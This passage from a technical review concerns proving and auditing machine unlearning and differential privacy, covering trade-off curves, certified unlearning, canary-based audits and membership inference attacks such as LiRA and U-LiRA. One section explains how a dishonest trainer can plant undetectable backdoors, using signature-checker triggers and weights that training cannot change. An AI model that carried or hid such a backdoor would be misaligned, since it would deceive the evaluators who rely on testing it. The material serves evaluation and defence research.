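At an epsilon of 3 and a delta of zero, the first constraint still keeps the miss rate at 4.7 percent or higher, so power cannot exceed about 95 percent. On the graph, the two constraints are straight lines that the trade-off curve cannot cross. An attack that succeeds more often than they allow disproves the stated epsilon, and auditors use this fact to estimate epsilon from attacks.

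Delta is the highest power that an attack with no false alarms can have. Suppose a careless procedure publishes a person's record with probability 0.1 and otherwise reveals nothing about it, so that its epsilon is 0 and its delta is 0.1. A Gaussian separation of 0.25 looks equally harmful by one common measure, the most by which an attack's power can exceed its false-alarm rate, which is about 10 percentage points in both cases. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, however, the best attack detects 10 percent of the records in the careless case and only 0.2 percent in the Gaussian case.

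Because of such differences, Dong and colleagues propose stating the guarantee as a whole curve. Under their definition, f-differential privacy, the developer chooses a curve f and proves that the trade-off curve for any two datasets differing in one record never falls below it. A single pair of epsilon and delta can be a poor summary of such a guarantee. For example, a separation of 1 satisfies the older definition with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.127, and also with an epsilon of 3 and a delta of 0.0016. At 5 percent false alarms, the true limit on power is 26 percent. The limit calculated from the first pair is almost exactly that, but the limit from the second is 95 percent. If a developer reports only the second pair because its delta is small, readers will think the guarantee is much weaker than it is.

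These guarantees usually cover one person's record in one release, so an absence claim that is sound for one record in one model can fail for a group of records or a series of models. If ten people ask for deletion together, a separation of at most 0.3 for each of them guarantees only that the separation for the group is at most 3. Separation grows more slowly across repeated releases. If the evidence from each release is independent and Gaussian, separation grows with the square root of the number of releases, so an attacker needs 100 models, each with a separation of 0.3 and fresh randomness, to reach a separation of 3. In either case, the limit on power at a 5 percent false alarm rate rises from 9 to 91 percent.

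When epsilon is small, a failed attack adds almost nothing to the proof. This is the clearest case of Shrishak's objection to deletion checks. At an epsilon of 0.1, an attack with a 5 percent false alarm rate would fail at least 94 percent of the time even if the developer had used the record.

### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning applies the same kind of proof to deletion. The developer proves a lower bound on the trade-off curve between the treated and reference models. The bound holds for every attack on the treated model, so the developer does not need to guess which attacks people will try.

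*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) applies this to membership inference attacks that try to tell deleted examples from ones the model never saw. At an epsilon of 0.1 and a negligible delta, the attacker can say "deleted" at most 10 percentage points more often for deleted examples than for unseen ones. Once epsilon passes about 1.1, the limit exceeds 100 points and no longer constrains the attacker.

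An experiment by Tu and colleagues shows how far attacks can fall short of what a guarantee allows. They trained image classifiers with differential privacy at an epsilon of 50 or more and scored them on a scale where 1 means that no attack has any advantage. At an epsilon of 50, an attack could still succeed completely under the theorem. Yet four standard attacks achieved so little that a model scored 0.97 before any unlearning. Either the noise added in training had hidden nearly all trace of the data or the attacks had missed it, and neither the theorem nor the score can show which. A model trained with no privacy protection and no unlearning still scored 0.59, which they attribute partly to weak attacks.

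The method in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* shows how a developer can obtain a certificate:

1. The developer starts from the trained parameters and takes one Newton step. This uses the slope and curvature of the training loss to estimate where the parameters would have ended up without the deleted records.
2. The estimate misses the retrained parameters by some distance. The proof shows that, with high probability, the distance is at most some number r.
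3. The developer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of r/ε to every parameter.

An attacker then has to distinguish two Gaussian distributions whose centres are at most r apart and whose standard deviation is r/ε. Only the direction between the centres helps the attacker, so the separation is at most ε standard deviations, however many parameters the model has. (This ε measures Gaussian separation and is on a different scale from the epsilon of differential privacy.) The paper's simulations mostly use ε = 0.75. At that value, an attack with a 5 percent false alarm rate can have at most 19 percent power. This limit holds even if the attacker knows the whole dataset, as long as the noise stays secret.

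The noise reduces the model's accuracy, but the reduction can be small. In simulations of logistic regression with as many parameters as training examples, the extra prediction error shrank roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. It did not shrink when the researchers used noise suited to the older definition with a delta of zero.

The proof relies on restrictive assumptions. It covers models such as logistic regression, whose loss is convex, so training has a single best solution for the Newton step to move toward, whereas deep networks have many. The loss must also be smooth, and the input features must rarely take extreme values. For the model to stay accurate, the number of deletions must grow more slowly than the fourth root of the number of training examples (about 32 for a million examples).

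Another method, certified deep unlearning, extends the Newton step to deep networks. Brimhall and colleagues tested it on an image classifier, and their adversary could always distinguish the treated models from retrained ones at every noise level they tried, from 0.00001 to 0.1. A certificate with a large epsilon allows this, so the result need not contradict the proof. Brimhall and colleagues also prove that if a developer uses differential privacy to get a certificate so strong that the adversary's advantage is negligible, the model becomes no more useful than one with random parameters.

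Some deletion requests concern a whole domain, such as toxic language, and nobody can list every record that belongs to it. In *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, Pandey and Kulkarni (2026) treat the unwanted domain and the material to keep as two probability distributions. They ask which samples a developer should delete so that the remaining data is easy to distinguish from the unwanted domain and hard to distinguish from the material to keep. The first requirement sets an upper bound on one trade-off curve, and the second sets a lower bound on another.

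For Gaussian distributions, the farthest the edited data can be from the unwanted domain is the distance between the centres of the unwanted domain and the material to keep, plus the drift the developer allows from the material to keep. If the centres are 2 apart and the allowed drift is 0.5, the limit is 2.5. The guarantees for two practical deletion algorithms fall short of this limit, partly because the algorithms have to estimate the centres from samples.

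The guarantee covers only the edited data, and the unwanted influence may still reappear in a model trained on it. Processing can make two distributions harder to tell apart, so an upper bound on the curve for the data need not hold for the model. The results also assume that the distributions belong to known families and that someone has already sorted the samples into wanted and unwanted. One such family, the Poisson distribution, might describe how often a word appears in a text, but none of the families describes whole documents.

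### Functions that no efficient attack can find

A trade-off curve assumes an attacker with unlimited computing time. Real attackers have less, so they may be unable to use evidence they have, just as someone may hold an encrypted message but have no practical way to read it. This can happen with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets someone change a model's output by altering the input slightly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect.

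In one example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key and, for a fee, tells applicants how to change a few of the last digits of the amount requested so that the model approves the loan. The bank can test the model on as many ordinary applications as it likes without noticing anything, because inputs that trigger the backdoor almost never arise by chance.

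One construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it controls the output when the signature is valid. Finding a trigger, an input with a valid signature, without the key would require forging a signature, which is infeasible if there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An expert who inspected the weights might notice the checker but still could not find a trigger.

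Training the model further may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rebuild any neural network so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes its weights. A relearning attack on such a network would fail whether or not the network had the capability, although an evaluator should be suspicious of a model that training cannot change.

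A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves unchanged. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An evaluator would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable to tell these numbers from honestly drawn ones. This backdoor is easier to copy than the first because the trigger is the same secret change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can use it on others.

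In principle, an attacker with unlimited computing time could find these backdoors, but every efficient attack does little or no better than guessing. So no efficient test can establish that an arbitrary model has no hidden function. The same limit applies to claims of robustness, because a classifier that can be fooled by a small change to any input may be indistinguishable from one that small changes can never fool.

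The proofs do not imply that ordinary models contain such functions. A signature checker is deliberately engineered, and the proofs give no reason to think that honest training or incomplete unlearning would produce one by accident. The version that stays hidden from someone with the weights covers only networks with one hidden layer of random features, and the paper left open whether it extends to networks whose layers are all trained by gradient descent.

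Outsiders cannot trigger a backdoor without the key, so a claim that they will rarely bring out the behaviour can still be true of a model that has one, though a claim that nobody can bring it out is false because the trainer has the key. This result therefore matters little to an evaluator checking a developer's honest attempt at unlearning, but an evaluator who receives a model from a party with a motive to hide something cannot rely on attacks alone.

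That second evaluator can check the training instead of the model. Cryptographic methods let a trainer prove that they ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data, though this takes considerably more computing. The check must also cover the random numbers used in training, which the evaluator could supply, and it is much harder to apply when the trainer chooses the algorithm. The evaluator can also disable a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the outputs. This works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but a trainer who knows the noise level in advance can design a trigger to survive it.

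## Turning attack results into a bound on what remains

A certificate sets a maximum on what any attack could detect, but most models don't have one, so evaluators have only attack results. A privacy audit uses those results to set a minimum, but not a maximum, for epsilon, the main parameter of a differential-privacy guarantee. For example, if an attack succeeds more often than an epsilon of 1 would allow, the true epsilon must be above 1.

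This makes audits good at catching mistakes. When the minimum from an audit is higher than the epsilon a developer claims to have proved, either the proof or the code is wrong. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) used an audit this way to show that an algorithm was flawed.

### An audit with 1,000 models

The basic procedure, described in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), compares many models trained on two slightly different datasets. With invented numbers, it might go like this:

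1. The auditor makes a canary, an example to plant in the training data so that there is a known trace to find. It could be a photograph with the wrong label.
2. The auditor trains 1,000 models, each with fresh randomness, and plants the canary in the training data of 500 of them, chosen at random.
3. The attack examines each model and reports whether the canary was in its training data.
4. The auditor counts the results. Suppose the attack flags 100 of the 500 models with the canary and 25 of the 500 without it.
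5. The auditor puts limits on the attack's true power and false-alarm rate, to allow for luck.
6. The auditor converts these limits into a minimum for epsilon.

The observed power is 20 percent and the observed false-alarm rate is 5 percent, but another 1,000 models would give slightly different rates. Auditors usually allow for this with Clopper-Pearson limits, which use exact binomial probabilities rather than a bell-curve approximation. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 7.3 percent, because at that rate there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of seeing 25 or fewer false alarms in 500 models. By the same reasoning, the lower limit on power is 16.6 percent. Limits calculated this way are both correct at least 95 percent of the time.

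When delta is zero, differential privacy keeps an attack's power below e^ε times its false-alarm rate, so

ε ≥ ln(0.166 / 0.073) = 0.82.

The second constraint, which compares true negatives with false negatives, gives ln(0.927 / 0.834) = 0.11, so the auditor reports the larger figure from the first constraint. If the guarantee being tested has a positive delta, the auditor subtracts delta from each numerator before dividing.

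This result refutes a claim that epsilon is 0.5, but not a claim that it is 1. The raw rates would have given ln(0.20 / 0.05) = 1.39, which would have seemed to refute both claims. With 5,000 models on each side and the same rates, the bound would rise to about 1.2.

*Debugging Differential Privacy* shows why the raw rates are unsafe. If an attack correctly flags a single model and raises no false alarms, the raw ratio has a denominator of zero, which implies an infinite epsilon. Two more trials could add one false alarm and one miss, making the two rates equal and leaving no evidence of a leak.

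Luck can also affect the bound through the attack's settings. Most attacks produce a score, and the auditor chooses the cutoff above which a score counts as an alarm. Trying many cutoffs on the same models and keeping the best would inflate the bound. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) avoids this by choosing a set of cutoffs on separate calibration runs and dividing the permitted error among them. With ten cutoffs, each limit may be wrong only 0.25 percent of the time instead of 2.5 percent, so all the limits are wider.

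### The ceiling set by the number of models

Suppose the attack classifies all 1,000 models correctly. With no errors in 500 models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.74 percent, and so could the miss rate. The audit therefore proves only that epsilon is at least 4.9, even if the model has memorised the canary completely and the true epsilon is infinite.

| Models on each side | Most that a perfect attack can prove |
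|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing |
| 50 | ε ≥ 2.6 |
| 500 | ε ≥ 4.9 |
| 5,000 | ε ≥ 7.2 |
| 50,000 | ε ≥ 9.5 |

These figures assume a delta of zero and the same 95 percent confidence as before. Each tenfold increase in models raises the largest epsilon an audit can prove by only about 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. Proving an epsilon of 10 would take about 81,000 models on each side. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) finds the same logarithmic growth and concludes that auditing large values of epsilon accurately needs very large samples. Testing ten cutoffs also lowers the maximum, from 4.9 to 4.4 for 500 models on each side.

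### Why a low bound is weak evidence of absence

Of the same 1,000 models, an attack with 9 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 45 with the canary and 25 without. The lower limit on its power is 6.6 percent, below the 7.3 percent upper limit on its false-alarm rate, so the audit cannot prove that the canary left any trace. Yet a blunt attack would have these rates against a trace that the best attack would detect 91 percent of the time.

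The counts make it very unlikely that this attack's power exceeds 12 percent, which could support a low-rate claim about attackers who use the same method, but they do not limit the power of a better attack. Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026) make a similar point in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*: samples alone can give a lower limit on a related measure of leakage, but an upper limit needs extra assumptions about how the leakage behaves. For instance, if a training procedure published its data in one run out of a million, an auditor who trained 1,000 models would almost certainly miss it.

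If a bound is low even though the model leaks, the auditor may have run too few trials, used a weak attack or planted canaries that the model was unlikely to memorize. A shortage of trials is the easiest of these problems to diagnose, because the auditor can compare the bound with the ceiling and with the figure from the raw rates. Training more models can raise the bound, but with the attack that has 9 percent power, the bound can never exceed ln(9/5), or about 0.59.

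A better attack can raise the bound without any change to the model. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, audited image classifiers trained with DP-SGD, the standard differentially private training method, which limits each example's influence on a training step and adds noise. The usual attack ranked canaries by how badly the classifier did on each one. The stronger attack used a second model, trained on images the classifier had never seen, to predict how the classifier would normally score a given image. It then looked for canaries with unusual scores. In one setting with 20,000 training images, the average bound rose from 0.098 to 0.268. As an estimate of the leak, 0.098 would have been too low by a factor of at least 2.7, and the second attack may not be the best possible either.

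The choice of canary matters because epsilon covers the most exposed record, while an audit measures leakage only from the records it tests. If a model memorises unusual medical histories but not typical ones, an audit with typical patients will find little. A poor choice of non-members can also hide memorisation. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Even and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs with many near-identical frames of the same animal. If one frame is in the training data and the next is not, the model may respond to them alike. An attack will then fail to tell them apart even if the model has memorised the animal.

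Auditors therefore often make the test as favourable to the attack as they can. Kim and colleagues, for example, choose the model's starting parameters so that training will be as sensitive as possible to the canary. This is legitimate because the guarantee is supposed to hold in the worst case, but the resulting bound doesn't measure how exposed an ordinary record is.

### What "empirical epsilon" means

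The result of an audit is more accurately called a lower bound than an "empirical epsilon", the name many papers use. That name suggests a measurement of the true value that might be somewhat too high or too low. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), which presents an auditing tool from Meta, calls the result a lower bound but also describes the approach as "measuring the actual privacy loss through empirical evaluation".

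Their results show how much the empirical epsilon depends on the attack. They ran two versions of a likelihood-ratio attack on an image classifier. The version that used shadow models trained with and without each example gave an empirical epsilon of 2.37, and the version that used only shadow models trained without it gave 1.11. Both figures describe the same classifier, so neither can be its privacy loss.

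The term also covers different calculations. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), it is a lower bound calculated from Clopper-Pearson limits, as in the example with 1,000 models. PrivacyGuard's standard method instead calculates a 95 percent interval at each of several hundred cutoffs and reports the highest upper end. That number may be useful as a warning, but the auditor cannot state it as a minimum with 95 percent confidence. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) discusses further methods, including one that produces a Bayesian interval, and cautions that comparing this interval with Clopper-Pearson limits may be slightly unfair because the two express uncertainty differently.

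Selection can also enter less visibly. Liu and colleagues tried every number of guesses from ten up to the maximum, in steps of ten, and reported the highest bound for each run, as earlier papers had done. Their bounds are therefore somewhat too high for the stated confidence, but the comparison between the two attacks is fairer because they treated both the same way.

An empirical epsilon of 0.2 is therefore best reported as "at least 0.2, according to this attack, with these canaries and this many trials". Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the estimate is low because the model is private or because the audit was poor.

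### Audits with fewer training runs

Training 1,000 models is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. Researchers have looked for designs that need less compute, but each has a drawback.

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) shows that the bound from a many-run audit approaches the true epsilon for any algorithm, given the best datasets and attack and enough runs. In practice, a meaningful bound takes hundreds or thousands of runs.

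The auditor can plant many canaries in one model instead of one canary in many models. In the method from *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), the auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains the model once and scores every canary. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

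If delta is zero, the auditor should get no more guesses right than if each guess had a probability of e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of being right. Suppose the auditor makes 200 guesses and gets 140 right. The lower 95 percent limit on the success rate is about 64 percent, which gives an epsilon of at least 0.58. If the auditor made 1,000 guesses and got them all right, a single training run would give a lower bound of 5.8 on epsilon.

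It would be natural to add more and more canaries, since each is cheap. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) asks whether this could go on without limit, and notes that the method is not tight even for simple Gaussian noise with every setting carefully tuned. Keinan and colleagues explain why with three toy algorithms that have an infinite epsilon but look almost private to any one-run audit:

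- One algorithm picks a random record and publishes it. This exposes one person completely, but an auditor who needs many guesses has no information about the others and does little better than chance.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If the probability is 2 percent, the auditor's best expected accuracy is 51 percent. Any audit with few runs has this problem.
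- The last one takes a list of ones and zeros and reveals only whether the number of ones is odd. Someone who knows every entry but one can work out the missing entry. The one-run auditor has randomised all the entries and can only guess.

Keinan and colleagues call the problem in the last case interference, and find it a large obstacle for DP-SGD, where each training step adds together the effects of many examples. The more canaries the auditor plants, the more they can obscure one another. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* used many runs for this reason, judging that one-run audits of DP-SGD are not tight enough even with powerful attackers. A low one-run bound can therefore result from the design of the audit, even when the attack is the best available.

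**Stopping early.** An auditor who must fix the number of models in advance has to guess, because the number needed depends on how strong the leak is. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues, 2026) says that sample sizes in privacy audits often exceed the theoretical minimum by two to three orders of magnitude. Its audit adds outputs gradually and stops once there is enough evidence of a violation.

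Kutta and colleagues' method does this with limits that hold whenever testing stops. These limits are wider than those of an ordinary test, which would raise too many false alarms if repeated after each new result. In a simulation with no real effect, they repeatedly applied a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. By the 200th observation, it had raised at least one false alarm in about 24 percent of cases, and with unlimited testing a false alarm is certain.

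It also tests a claim about the whole trade-off curve rather than one pair of epsilon and delta. The auditor measures the attack's false-alarm and miss rates and checks whether the point they define falls clearly below the curve the developer promised. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the point and the curve, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many samples. In one comparison on simple noise-adding algorithms with small epsilons, the audit needed roughly 10 to 25 percent of the samples used by an earlier sequential method.

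Kutta and colleagues prove that their audit will eventually detect any violation, provided the attack's own error rates lie below the promised curve. If the attack is too weak, the audit can run forever without detecting a violation. Stopping early also saves work mainly when there is a violation to find. If the guarantee holds, the auditor continues to the set limit and can conclude only that the audit failed to refute the guarantee.

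A regulator or outside researcher may have no way to train the model even once. For this case, Cebere and colleagues propose an audit that uses examples known to be in the training data and others known to be absent. The audit can mislead if the two groups differ for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, if the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023, an attack could separate them by vocabulary even if the model had leaked nothing.

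They correct for this by estimating, from each example alone, how likely it is to be a member. If someone could already tell with near certainty that a book was in the training data, a correct guess from the attack counts for little. The audit usually discards such guesses and keeps those about examples that could have come from either group. This leaves fewer useful guesses, which reduces the audit's power.

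In one test they audited GPT-2-small, an early language model, after further training on Wikipedia text, using machine-generated text as the non-members. After 150 passes through the data, the uncorrected audit gave a minimum Gaussian separation of 1.856, while the corrected one gave 0.670 to 0.758, depending on how they estimated membership from the text. A separation of 0.670 means that the best attack could detect at least 16 percent of members at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

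When the member and non-member groups barely overlap, the correction reduces the bound to zero. This happened when Cebere and colleagues used emails from the energy company Enron as members and a collection of spam-research emails as non-members, because the two sets were so easy to tell apart. The zero resulted from the choice of emails and is no reason to think the model had forgotten Enron's. Even a non-zero bound depends on the membership estimates, which other researchers can show to be wrong but nobody can fully verify.

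### An audit of unlearning methods

Unlearning requires a change to the design, because the guarantee usually covers any set of records that someone asks to delete, not just a single record. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) adapted the one-run method in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. They divided a pool of data into batches. In each run, they trained a model on the data to keep and a random half of the batches, then ran the unlearning algorithm on those batches. They never trained the model on the other half.

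The attacker has the treated model, its initial parameters and the order of the training data, and has practised on separate calibration runs. The attacker then guesses which batches the model was once trained on. If unlearning has worked perfectly, the guesses will be right half the time on average. The auditor repeats the whole process and converts the average number of correct guesses into a lower bound on epsilon. The auditor then halves the result, because two treated models that are each within epsilon of the retrained model can be up to twice epsilon apart.

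The researchers tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and language models on the works of Shakespeare. In the CIFAR-100 tests, the pool to unlearn contained 4,500 images, drawn either at random or mostly from classes absent from the images to keep. The table gives the minimum epsilon for heuristic methods, which come with no proof that applies to these models.

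| Unlearning method | Images drawn at random | Images from mostly separate classes |
|---|---|---|
| A Newton step away from the removed images, plus noise | 142.5 | 10 |
| Further training on the images to keep | 81.5 | 84 |
| Training in reverse on the removed images, then further training on the rest | 79.5 | 86 |
| Alternating the two, with every second step in reverse | 101 | 0 |
| Alternating the two, with every fifth step in reverse | 96 | 66 |

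The method in the third row might have passed a simpler check. With images drawn at random, its treated model correctly classified 59 percent of the removed images, compared with 54 percent of images it had never seen. The audit still shows that the removed images had left a clear trace.

The Newton-step method's certificate holds only for convex losses, and the high bound of 142.5 suggests that the certificate does not carry over to this network. Adding more noise reduced the bound to 0.20 but also reduced accuracy on new images from 51 to 19 percent.

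These epsilons are on a larger scale than the usual values for differential privacy because they concern a whole set of removed images, and the evidence accumulates over 3,000 guesses per run. By the paper's formula, guessing correctly about two-thirds of the time is enough for a bound of 80. In an ordinary one-run audit, which concerns one record at a time, the same accuracy would give an epsilon of about 0.7. The large bounds show that the set as a whole left a trace, but not that an attacker could identify any given image with confidence. They also assume a delta of zero, and the paper's extension to a positive delta gives no useful bound at these settings.

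The bounds were very small for two methods with proofs that do cover neural networks. One of them, model clipping, shrinks the parameters and adds noise at each of many steps before training on the remaining data. Its bound was about zero at every setting, including one where the guaranteed upper limit on epsilon was 100,000.

That last result does not test the guarantee, because no outcome could have refuted it. The audits of certified methods used only six batches of 750 images, so there were 20 ways to choose three of them. The formula gives a ceiling of 4.00 for ten perfect runs and about 6.4 for the 100 runs the researchers used. That figure is then halved, so even a perfect attack could have proved an epsilon of only about 3.2. Using more batches would raise the ceiling, but each batch would be smaller and harder to detect.

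The other certified method, rewind-to-delete, returns to an earlier copy of the model and retrains it from there without the removed data. Its proof requires every training step to use the whole dataset, and under that restriction the original classifier reached only about 4 percent accuracy. With accuracy that low, there may have been almost nothing to unlearn, in which case the attack would have failed before the unlearning too.

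Sarmasarkar and colleagues checked how much their audit might miss by testing it on simpler models, where the effect of the noise is easier to calculate. When they added noise directly to the parameters of a linear regression, the audit gave a bound of 2.5 for a certified epsilon of 10. For a Newton-step method on a one-parameter model, it gave a bound of 1.5 for a certified epsilon of 50. On logistic regression the bound was zero, probably because the worst data they could construct moved the model only 0.003 percent as far as the proof allows for, so the noise was far larger than that data required. A gap between a certificate and an audit can come from a conservative proof as well as from a weak attack.

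In all these tests the null hypothesis is that the guarantee holds, so a bound below the promised epsilon means only that the auditor failed to find a violation. For model clipping, the proof provides the assurance, and the audit checks for gross errors in the code. Heuristic methods have no such proof. One of them, training in reverse on the removed passages, gave a bound of 0.17 on the Shakespeare text, which is lower than some of the bounds for certified methods on simple models. The same method gave bounds of about 80 on the images. The low bound on text may mean that the method worked better there or that the attack worked worse.

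## How much weak attacks miss when they look for deleted data

An evaluator can find out whether a low result comes from the model or from the attack by attacking the same models again with a better method. Researchers have done this for unlearning and other privacy defences, and the better attacks usually revealed leaks that the first ones missed.

### One rule for everyone or one rule per example

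Most attacks in the unlearning literature apply one rule to every example. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so an attacker might conclude that a classifier was trained on any photograph it labels correctly with more than 90 percent confidence. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues call this a population attack in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024).

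The weakness of using one confidence cutoff for every example is that some examples are harder than others. Suppose a classifier is 99 percent confident about a clear photograph of a dog whether or not it trained on that photograph. For a blurred photograph, its confidence is about 80 percent if it trained on it and 30 percent if it didn't. A 90 percent cutoff always flags the clear photograph as training data and never flags the blurred one, regardless of whether the classifier trained on them. A separate cutoff of 55 percent for the blurred photograph would usually give the right answer.

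A per-example attack makes a separate rule for each example. The best known is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022. It works like this:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the example in their training data and some without it.
2. The attacker records each shadow model's confidence p in the correct label and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). On this scale the values look more like a bell curve.
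3. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the values from models that trained on the example and another to the values from models that didn't.
4. The attacker computes the same value for the target model and divides its probability density under the first Gaussian by its density under the second.

For the blurred photograph, the two Gaussians might have averages of 1.39 and −0.85 (the converted values of 80 and 30 percent) and a standard deviation of 1. If the target model is 70 percent confident, its converted value is 0.85. That value is about 3.6 times as likely if the model trained on the photograph as if it did not.

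LiRA comes closer to the best possible test than a population attack does because it estimates the likelihood ratio, which is the optimal test statistic under the Neyman-Pearson lemma. It is still an approximation because it reduces a whole model to one number per example and assumes that these numbers follow bell curves, so a better attack may exist.

Hayes and colleagues adapted LiRA to unlearning as U-LiRA. In U-LiRA, the shadow models trained on the example also go through the unlearning method being tested. The attacker can then learn what a forgotten example looks like, which may differ a lot from a remembered one.

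### An experiment with 10,240 unlearned models

To compare the two kinds of attack, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 copies of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They trained each copy on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then ran an unlearning method on each classifier 40 times, each time with a different forget set of 200 images from one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. Half of these served as shadow models and half as targets. For every image in the class, U-LiRA had 128 shadow models that had unlearned the image and 128 that had never trained on it.

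The population attack was the strongest of several that they tried. They trained a simple classifier on the target model's outputs for half of the forgotten images and an equal number of unseen ones, then tested it on the rest. Training on outputs from the model under attack gave it an advantage over U-LiRA.

Before any unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. After the two best unlearning methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55 percent, while U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the population attack scored 55 percent, U-LiRA would score between 60 and 65 percent.

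An evaluator who had tried both attacks only on the untreated models would have had no reason to prefer one to the other. But unlearning changes what a trace of the data looks like, so the evaluator has to measure an attack's power on models that have been through it. Suppose an attack makes both kinds of error equally often, and an example has an even chance of having been in the training data. If the attack is 78 percent accurate, its failure to flag the example lowers that chance to 22 percent. If its accuracy has dropped to 55 percent after unlearning, the same failure lowers the chance only to 45 percent. An evaluator who still assumed 78 percent accuracy would greatly overrate the evidence.

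The unlearning methods did have some effect, since U-LiRA's accuracy fell too. The population attack ranked the methods in much the same order as U-LiRA. An attack that takes little compute may therefore be enough for a developer who only wants to choose between similar methods, but its score is a poor guide to how much of the data's influence remains.

U-LiRA's results for individual images showed that every method made some of the forgotten images easier to identify than they had been before unlearning. One method, which trains in reverse on the forgotten images and normally on the rest, also made the attack more successful on nearly 70 percent of the images that the model was supposed to keep. A test run only on the forgotten images would have missed this effect.

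Hayes and colleagues repeated the comparison on PaLM 2, a language model from Google. They trained it further on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers and 300 planted ones: 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts, such as a person's salary, and 100 false or hostile answers. They then tried to make the model unlearn one planted group at a time. With only ten shadow models on each side, U-LiRA was about 80 percent accurate or better on the private facts and the false or hostile answers, far above the population attack.

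The results for the random strings were different. In one series of tests, U-LiRA's accuracy dropped sharply after two passes of unlearning, then climbed back to where it had started. The unlearning had overshot, so the model assigned the strings a lower probability than a model that had never seen them would. An evaluator who tested only after the second pass would have reported a success that depended on stopping at exactly the right time.

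### Averages and the most exposed person

U-LiRA's average accuracy can still hide a few people whose data is easy to detect. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with an absurd defence called "name and shame", which ignores everything in a dataset except one person's record and announces whether that record is there. In a test on 50,000 records, an attack's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most 0.002 percentage points. By the usual measures, this is nearly perfect privacy, even though the defence fully exposes that one person. The developer could improve the score further by adding more records to the test.

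Ordinary models show a milder version of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 classifiers trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure how exposed each image was. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, LiRA detected 4 percent of training images overall. For the most exposed image, it identified 99.9 percent of the models trained on it. The most exposed images were mostly mislabelled, ambiguous or odd, such as a boat on land.

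Based on these figures, how much a failed attack shows depends on which record it targets. If LiRA fails on a randomly chosen record, a 50 percent chance that the record was in the training data falls only to 49 percent, but for the most exposed image it falls to 0.1 percent. An evaluator who wants to learn from failed attacks should therefore test the most exposed records, which are also the ones a privacy claim most needs to cover.

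Training 20,000 models for every defence would take too much computation, so Aerni and colleagues planted 500 canaries resembling the most exposed examples and trained 64 models for each of five defences. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, detection rates were 2 to more than 50 times higher than in an evaluation on ordinary images. They concluded that earlier evaluations had underestimated leakage by an order of magnitude.

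Their results also qualify the finding that weak attacks rank methods correctly. One of the five defences trains the released model only on synthetic images generated by another model. It looked the most private when tested on ordinary images, but the attack detected 72 percent of members among the canaries, and only one defence did worse. The unlearning methods that Hayes and colleagues ranked were fairly similar. A weak evaluation can get the order wrong when defences work in very different ways and the concern is the most exposed person.

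Attacks on unlearned models also miss more when their targets are chosen at random. Naderloui and colleagues put highly memorised examples into the forget set alongside ordinary ones and attacked only the memorised ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, their attack detected up to 54 percent of the chosen text sequences that a language model had supposedly forgotten. U-LiRA also did better on these targets, so the choice of examples explains part of what earlier tests missed.

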